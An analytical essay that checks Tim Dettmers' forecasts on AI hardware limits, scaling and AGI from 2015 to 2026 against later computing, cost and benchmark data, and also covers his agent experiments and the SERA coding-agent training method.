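Dettmers anticipated the reply that good algorithms might need less computing power than the brain, and called it "rather arrogant". He writes that nobody knows how the brain learns, so nobody can promise to improve on it. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to optimise an organ that uses a great deal of energy. Animals have about as many neurons as their food can support, and humans could sustain so many only after cooking made more calories available. He also considers the claim unfalsifiable, since success would prove it but no failure could disprove it.

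The evolutionary argument is the stronger of the two. It gives a reason to expect few wasted neurons, but evolution was optimising for survival and was limited to living cells, 20 watts and a skull small enough to fit through the birth canal. An engineer with other materials and a larger power supply has different constraints. The charge of unfalsifiability is weaker, because Dettmers' own forecast depends on the opposite claim, that no algorithm could do the same work with much less computation, and he has no proof of that either.

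He was more open to an analogy he attributes to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks. Bird flight is extremely complicated, but a simple account of airflow around a wing is enough to build an aeroplane. Dettmers saw some truth in this and asked which details are essential and which can be left out. He does not answer that question in the essay, though his estimate depends on the answer.

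Scott LeGrand, another commenter, doubted that human-level computing was the right target, since an octopus solves problems and plans with about 500 million neurons. Dettmers agreed that specialised programs would need far less computing power than a brain, but he thought a singularity would require an AI that could understand many fields and improve itself without human help. When a reader called Paul replied that AI could speed up human progress long before that, Dettmers admitted that he had thought "a bit in black and white" and said that a singularity would probably come gradually.

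### Twenty-one doublings

The forecast starts from the fastest supercomputer of the time, China's Tianhe-2. Supercomputer rankings usually use LINPACK, a benchmark of dense matrix calculations. Dettmers considered it misleading because it hardly tests memory and networks, and chose the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) instead. HPCG solves systems of equations whose coefficients are mostly zero, so the machine does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. On this test Tianhe-2 reached 0.58 petaFLOP/s, or 0.58×10^15 floating-point operations per second.

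Dividing 1.075×10^21 by that speed gives about 1.85 million, or 21 doublings. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Basis in the essay | Years per doubling | Brain-level computing | Implied HPCG record, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Moore's Law" | 1.05 | 2037 | 840 petaFLOP/s |
| Growth over the previous 60 years | 1.8 | 2053 | 40 petaFLOP/s |
| Slower growth | 3 | 2078 | 7.4 petaFLOP/s |

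The first row is mislabelled. Reaching 2037 requires a doubling about every year, but Moore's law, the trend towards more transistors per chip, usually means a doubling every two years. That rate would give 2057, later than the second row's date for the historical trend.

Dettmers favoured 2078 because network bandwidth doubled about every three years and he expected networks to become the main bottleneck. He also noted that memory bandwidth was almost static, that chip factories cost $9 billion and were getting 7% to 10% more expensive each year, and that transistors would approach the size of a few atoms around 2025. He called electricity the biggest hurdle. Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts, which cost about $23 million a year. Since he also believed HPCG greatly overstated the speed available for deep learning, he thought a date after 2100 might be close to correct.

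### The 2020 comment on classical and quantum computers

Five years later, posting as tim_dettmers on the discussion forum LessWrong, he went further and wrote that AGI would be physically impossible on classical computers. No structure can be smaller than an atom, a surface can shed only so much heat, and signals cannot travel faster than light. He expected chips to reach these limits within a couple of years and thought capability could realistically grow by about two more orders of magnitude. Adding machines would not help for long, because communication between them eventually slows the work more than the extra processors speed it up. He reported that doubling the number of GPUs already sometimes doubled the training time.

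He allowed for one exception, quantum computers. If the overhead of correcting their errors grew slowly enough, they would overtake classical machines in 2035 and be vastly more powerful by 2037. He wrote that the data at the time suggested it would not, and that it might also be impossible to load data into such a machine quickly enough. If quantum computing failed, he put the probability of AGI after that window at zero.

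Much of this forecast depends on Dettmers' definition of AGI, which required a system to respond like a competent human and never make "silly" errors. If "stupid mistakes" were allowed and a system only had to solve problems better than humans on average, he would largely agree with the much earlier dates of another forecaster in the discussion. The physical argument does not explain why a computer powerful enough to beat people on average could not meet the stricter standard.

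### What the hardware of 2026 shows

The forecast has held up well on HPCG. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, took the record in June 2026 with 22.00 petaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that it still led in November. LineShine's score is 38 times what Tianhe-2 scored 11 years earlier. That is a doubling every 2.1 years, which falls between Dettmers' middle and slow scenarios. At the same pace, the record would reach 10^21 FLOP/s in about 2059. Japan's Fugaku, which was already running in 2020, still ranks third with 16.00 petaFLOP/s.

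The result is different for AI data centres. The research group Epoch AI projected in *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* that Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. Epoch AI counts each H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. The site's rated speed would therefore be 2.8×10^21 FLOP/s, about 2.6 times Dettmers' estimate for the brain. It would have to sustain 39% of that speed to match the estimate in practice.

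Electricity use supports the calculation. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment in operation in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). With that supply, it could reach 10^21 FLOP/s even if each H100's worth of computing used 1,740 watts. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and newer chips do more computing per watt.

The rated speed of Colossus 2 is about 126,000 times LineShine's HPCG score. A factor of 100 comes from the type of calculation. LineShine reaches 2,198 petaFLOP/s on LINPACK, 100 times its HPCG score, because LINPACK lets a machine reuse each number many times. The remaining factor of about 1,260 comes from the size of the data centre, the use of 8-bit instead of 64-bit numbers, and the comparison of a rated speed with a measured one.

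The newest hardware also rarely enters the supercomputer rankings. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports that only 27 of the 500 systems on the November list were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. The list's organisers see growth moving to "AI factories", 翁 adds. The combined LINPACK speed of the 500 systems rose 4.4% in six months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

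Dettmers based his forecast on HPCG, and by that measure it is still on course. He chose HPCG to represent practical speed, but he was wrong to say that deep learning would run even slower. Neural networks, including the convolutional model from which he derived his 10^21 estimate, consist mainly of dense matrix multiplications that can be done with 8-bit numbers. Low-precision speed is therefore a fairer test of his argument, and by that measure hardware reached the required speed about half a century before 2078. This does not by itself refute his view of the singularity, since he treated such computing power as necessary but never as sufficient.

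A commenter called J R had spotted the weak point in 2016, pointing to a planned chip that dropped general-purpose computing to focus on deep learning and fast connections. Dettmers replied that this "might indeed be the future".

The limit of two orders of magnitude from 2020 has also proved too low. Carlsmith's report from that year puts Fugaku at about 4×10^17 FLOP/s, and Colossus 2 is rated nearly 7,000 times higher. Dividing by eight to allow for the shorter numbers still leaves a factor of almost 900. Much of the increase came from building larger sites. The record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*. In 2015 Dettmers had asked whether people were prepared to pay the costs, and doubted that anyone could justify a dedicated power plant for a supercomputer. Colossus 2's power supply is now about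 39 times that of Tianhe-2 and exceeds San Diego's average demand.

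## The 2025 argument that AGI will not happen, and the evidence since

On 10 December 2025 Dettmers returned to the limits of AI in "Why AGI Will Not Happen". He now bases his argument on the resources needed to move data and the growing resources needed for further progress, and no longer on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He blames belief in AGI (artificial general intelligence) on an "echo chamber" in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he thinks people treat computing as abstract and forget that it happens in physical machines.

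A computer has to bring distant information to where it calculates and combine it there. Smaller transistors let it calculate with fewer resources, but according to Dettmers, the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. A chip's larger caches use the same technology as its smallest one and are slower because they are further away. He writes that a maker could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations per second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough. He considers the transformer close to physically optimal because it does both jobs in about the simplest way possible: attention fetches distant information, and the feed-forward layers process it locally.

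### Whether GPUs have stopped improving

Dettmers claims that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, he argues, makers have added features that can each improve performance only once: 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for asynchronous copying, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He thinks going below 4 bits would bring only trade-offs. Better layouts for racks of GPUs could still help, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

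Price data contradict the 2018 date. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Its measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each value, so a move from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic does not count as progress by itself. NVIDIA's GB300, from 2025, is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, but part of that gain comes from Tensor Cores, a feature on Dettmers' list that the P100 lacked. The A100 of 2020 is a fairer starting point because it already had Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory. The GB300 offers about 3.6 times the A100's performance per dollar, a gain of 29% a year.

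The older measure, plain 32-bit arithmetic, does not show a peak in 2018 either. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses this measure for consistency, although the measure excludes the faster, less precise formats. Ponce's chart of the same data shows a roughly 100-fold rise between 2008 and 2022, steepest after 2017.

Dettmers' argument is stronger on memory. By NVIDIA's specifications, the GB300 does about 12 times as much bit-adjusted arithmetic as the A100, but its memory is only about five times as fast (8,000 GB per second against 1,555). Epoch AI's figures imply that the GB300 costs about 3.3 times as much, so memory bandwidth per dollar has grown only a little over 1.5 times in five years. Epoch AI also found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than the processors themselves, limited the supply of AI chips in 2025.

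Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software work at the cloud company Together AI, published the best-known reply a week after the post. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argued that large training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 often use only about 20% of their chips' rated speed, and running models often uses less than 10%. He also called current models a lagging indicator, because they were trained on older hardware and did not yet reflect the newest clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs.

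The 20% figure may be too low. Baobao Algorithm Notes calculated about 37% from public data in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*. In his buying guide, Dettmers puts the practical ceiling at about 65%, so better software could speed up such a run by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3, depending on which figure is right, but developers can make that gain only once. Low utilization when running models partly supports Dettmers, since much of it comes from waiting for memory.

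Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Dettmers stressed memory movement and Fu stressed unused capacity, but they agreed that the value of AI depends on putting it to use. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, takes a view close to Fu's. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one.

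Measurements from 2026 suggest that such gains are real. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 performed 20 times as well as the H100's generation on a benchmark that counts how many AI agents a system can serve at once. An H100 costs its owner $1.17 an hour and a GB300 $2.31, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. If the benchmark compares individual chips, the GB300 serves about ten times as many agents per dollar. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the GB300's advantage depends on racks that join 72 GPUs, an area where Dettmers thought some progress was still possible. NVIDIA has only recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin, so it is too early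 to judge his forecast that these gains will run out by 2027.

### How long scaling can continue

Dettmers' next premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. Physical resources take up space and interfere with each other when concentrated. Ideas have a similar problem, because a new idea in a mature field usually refines an old one and offers only a limited improvement. His example is particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have mostly ruled theories out. He refers to studies of "all kinds of fields" without naming any.

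He then applies the premise to AI, arguing that each further improvement from bigger models takes exponentially more computing power. While GPUs improved exponentially, they offset this growth, and developers' costs rose roughly linearly. He argues that without better GPUs, costs now grow exponentially, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". That window runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

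The history in this argument is mistaken. Computing power for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and GPUs never became five times cheaper in a year. Even if computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year, the recent rate, spending on a training run has to grow about 3.4 times a year to sustain that growth. Developers' costs were therefore already growing exponentially for years before 2025.

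AI companies may not be able to pay their rising computing costs for much longer. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and growing about fourfold a year. Two more years at that pace would raise the annual rate from $40 billion to $640 billion. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Construction should still continue through Dettmers' window. SemiAnalysis expects data centres to add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027 but considers 2028 less certain, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas.

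Capabilities were still rising in 2025, when Dettmers made his argument. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. As Globaia explains, the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 20-point gap works out to roughly 1.4 points a month.

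Dettmers' premise predicts a steady rise on this index from exponentially growing computing power. But whether progress looks linear depends on how it is measured. The evaluator METR estimates how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled person, and has found that this length grows exponentially. An employer who pays for finished work would not consider that linear progress. METR's tasks are mostly in software, however, so the trend may not hold for other work.

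Dettmers goes too far when he writes that no meaningful innovation is possible within an established sub-area because people have already thought of most things. The features on his own list of GPU improvements, from Tensor Cores to 4-bit arithmetic, were new ideas in an old field, and several brought large gains. He answers that such additions only postpone diminishing returns, since each soon reaches its own limit. That may be true of any single idea, but overall progress stops only when people run out of new ones, and the history of particle physics is little help in predicting when that will happen in AI.

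### Self-improvement and its limits

Dettmers calls superintelligence a fantasy. He rejects the idea that an AI as good as humans could improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself further, and set off runaway growth in capability. He argues that every improvement takes resources, and that a superintelligence would face the same exponential growth in resource needs as everyone else. He thinks it could fill gaps in what AI can do but not extend the frontier. He expects it to be little help with GPUs, high-bandwidth memory, neural network architectures or the software that runs models.

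This is a good argument against endless growth, but a much weaker one against a large acceleration that eventually levels off. Even if progress has a physical limit, several years' worth could happen in one year before reaching it. To rule that out, Dettmers has to show that the limit is close, for which he relies on his judgement that chips, transformers and serving software are all nearly optimal.

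Falling prices suggest more room for progress than Dettmers allows. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Chips account for a factor of only about 1.5. The remaining factor of three to seven must come from other sources, such as smaller models, better training, more efficient software and thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues also observe that many advances on the hardest benchmarks required more expensive models, which fits Dettmers' account of the frontier.

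AI already helps with one of the four areas Dettmers names, the software that runs models. According to Together AI, Fu also pointed out in his reply that current models can write fast GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's calculations on the chip, if a person guides them. On The MAD Podcast, Fu called this "final boss" work and said that agents had already crossed a threshold in it. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

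Rising use of agents does not show how much faster research goes. If agents did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and the last few per cent would add the most speed. A shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the speedup long before that, and the agents themselves cost more and more to run, as Dettmers would expect. Their growing use is therefore compatible with his denial of runaway progress, but Fu's example counts against his view that AI can do little to improve the software that runs models.

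### A definition that includes physical work

The title's claim also depends on how Dettmers defines AGI. He requires a system that can do everything humans can, including economically useful physical work, and complains that people in the Bay Area leave such work out. He argues that robots will have a limited impact. In his view, learning in robotics follows scaling laws like those of language models, but data from the physical world cost too much to collect and the details of that world are too complicated.

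He adds that general robots would bring little further gain, because specialised machines already run fully automated factories in China with a speed and precision that a general robot could not match. He thinks many unsolved problems, such as stitching a sleeve to a T-shirt, are not worth solving. At home, he can unload his dishwasher in two minutes and would rather fold his laundry himself to avoid creases.

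These examples leave out a lot of work. In the comments on the post (2025), Dirk Bruere asked about robots that care for old people and patients with dementia. Dettmers' premises also conflict. He includes physical tasks because they make up the largest part of the economy, then dismisses most of those outside factories as economically unimportant. If the work that robots cannot do is worth little, failing to do it is a poor reason to deny that a system is transformative. His point about data is more serious, and progress in language models does not answer it, because they learned from text that people had already written.

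The growing use of AI in mathematics shows how much the definition of AGI matters. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. A system could outdo people in every intellectual field and still not be AGI in Dettmers' sense if it could not do physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

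His earlier definition, from 2020, required AGI never to make silly errors and did not emphasize physical work. Little of the robotics argument applies if "AGI" means a system that can do most work at a computer. His case against that kind of AGI rests entirely on the limits to hardware and scaling.

### Open-weight models and the value of data centres

Dettmers considered the data centre construction then under way reasonable but precarious. He argued that the expensive hardware would become a liability if scaling stopped bringing worthwhile gains. Small Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai had come close to the frontier with few resources, and he preferred Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 for coding. He thought these developers could also switch to Huawei's chips to run their models.

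Large companies can also serve big models more cheaply, because this takes many GPUs working together and only a company with many users can keep them busy. Dettmers believes better free software could let others run a model of about 300 billion parameters just as efficiently, in which case the infrastructure advantage of the leading laboratories "might vanish overnight".

A year later, the small developers still trail the frontier by months. In October 2026, Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, with a score that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That delay matters for the hardest work, but many users can wait half a year, especially if the open model is cheaper.

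Scale is still an advantage. SemiAnalysis found that running a large DeepSeek model on a rack of GB300s was about eight to nine times cheaper per token than on AMD's MI355X chips at three different response speeds. At its lowest price, the rack handled about 1,100 requests at once, compared with 32 for the AMD system, which illustrates Dettmers' point that efficient serving needs a large user base.

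Computing capacity has not become a burden so far either. Epoch AI expects a shortage, particularly for agents that work with long contexts, and thinks it will drive up the price of the best models. According to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, the Council on Foreign Relations judged that DeepSeek's latest model was worse than leading American ones and that the company already lacked the computing power to offer it at scale. The model reportedly used Huawei chips, so the change of hardware that Dettmers foresaw has begun, but developers still have to obtain enough of them. Companies that own data centres have the advantage while demand exceeds supply. A fall in demand, or a clear end to the gains from scaling, would expose the risk Dettmers describes.

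### Agents at work, and a failure with email

Five weeks after denying that AGI would happen, Dettmers published "Use Agents or Be Left Behind?". He writes that agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, should produce more than 90% of code and text. He had used Anthropic's Claude Code for eight months, mostly for writing. A blog post took him about three hours instead of days: one hour of talking into a microphone, ten minutes for the agents and about two hours of editing. For grant proposals, an agent extracted the structure of successful examples sentence by sentence, then interviewed him until it had the content to fill that structure. A four-page draft took an hour and a half.

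He also discloses that an AI model wrote more than 95% of the text of both this post and "Why AGI Will Not Happen". He says he dictated the ideas, and the model organised them and imitated his style. The post is therefore a small example of how useful he finds the technology, but the disclosure does not weaken his argument against AGI, which depends on its premises.

Dettmers draws on his background in industrial automation to judge agents. He times each step of a job, then compares the time an agent would save with the time needed to set it up. His email agent failed this test. Reading a message took him about a minute and answering it 30 seconds. The agent could sort messages and draft replies, but he still had to read and correct the drafts and navigate a new interface. He spent more than 100 hours over two months on the system, including a second version built around the keyboard commands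 he knew best, but his timing showed that ordinary Gmail was still faster.

At 90 seconds a message, the 100 hours of work would have been enough to answer 4,000 emails by hand, so even a system that did everything would have had to handle 4,000 messages before it saved any time. Dettmers still recommends some attempts of this kind, because failures teach skills that make later automation worthwhile. He does not expect agents to make people unnecessary. Even if agents could do any task, limited computing power would keep them from doing every task at once, so someone would have to decide how to use it.

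### SERA and what Dettmers expects from small models

On 27 January 2026 Dettmers described SERA, or Soft-verified Efficient Repository Agents, a method for training coding agents that he developed at Ai2 with a small team led by his intern Ethan Shen. They started with 32 GPUs and later had 96. The usual way to make training examples is to put a bug into working code and run tests to confirm that it breaks something, which takes a lot of computing and engineering. SERA does without both the bug and the tests:

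1. Pick a random function in a correct codebase and tell a larger "teacher" model that there is a bug somewhere downstream of it.
2. Record the steps as the teacher looks for the imaginary bug and changes the code, often by tidying it or handling a missing case.
3. Have a model write a bug report that describes this change.
4. Give the report and the original code to the teacher and record a second attempt.
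5. Compare the two changes line by line and keep the example if they overlap enough, for instance by half.

The smaller model then trains on the recorded steps. Dettmers explains that imperfect examples still teach a model how to search and edit code. With a list of 51 common types of bug, a codebase of 1,000 functions can yield 51,000 examples. The team generated 7,000 in 19 GPU-days and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them, which then matched its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, on a particular codebase. With more data, the smaller model did better than the teacher, which had not been trained on that code. Reproducing the team's baseline, which beat the previous best open-source method, costs $500.

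Dettmers wrote that he "would not be surprised" if academic laboratories matched frontier performance on private code by the end of 2026. That deadline is a few weeks away, and the forecast is hard to check because outsiders cannot rerun tests on private code. SERA falls well short of frontier performance, because GLM-4.5-Air was not a frontier model even in January, and Dettmers concedes that a 32-billion-parameter model "will not give you frontier performance right now".

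Dettmers' enthusiasm for agents is consistent with his doubts about AGI. He measures AI by the work it saves and expects the benefits to come from spreading it through the economy. He attributes this approach to China and contrasts it with an American race to build the most capable model. An agent that drafts a proposal in 90 minutes is valuable by his standard even if it never learns to improve itself.

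The forecasts for small models depend more heavily on Dettmers' view of scaling. Small laboratories can catch up easily if frontier models stop improving, but otherwise they have to keep advancing too. Frontier models were still improving in 2026. Dettmers has continued to work on small models, most recently his models at 1.5 bits per weight.
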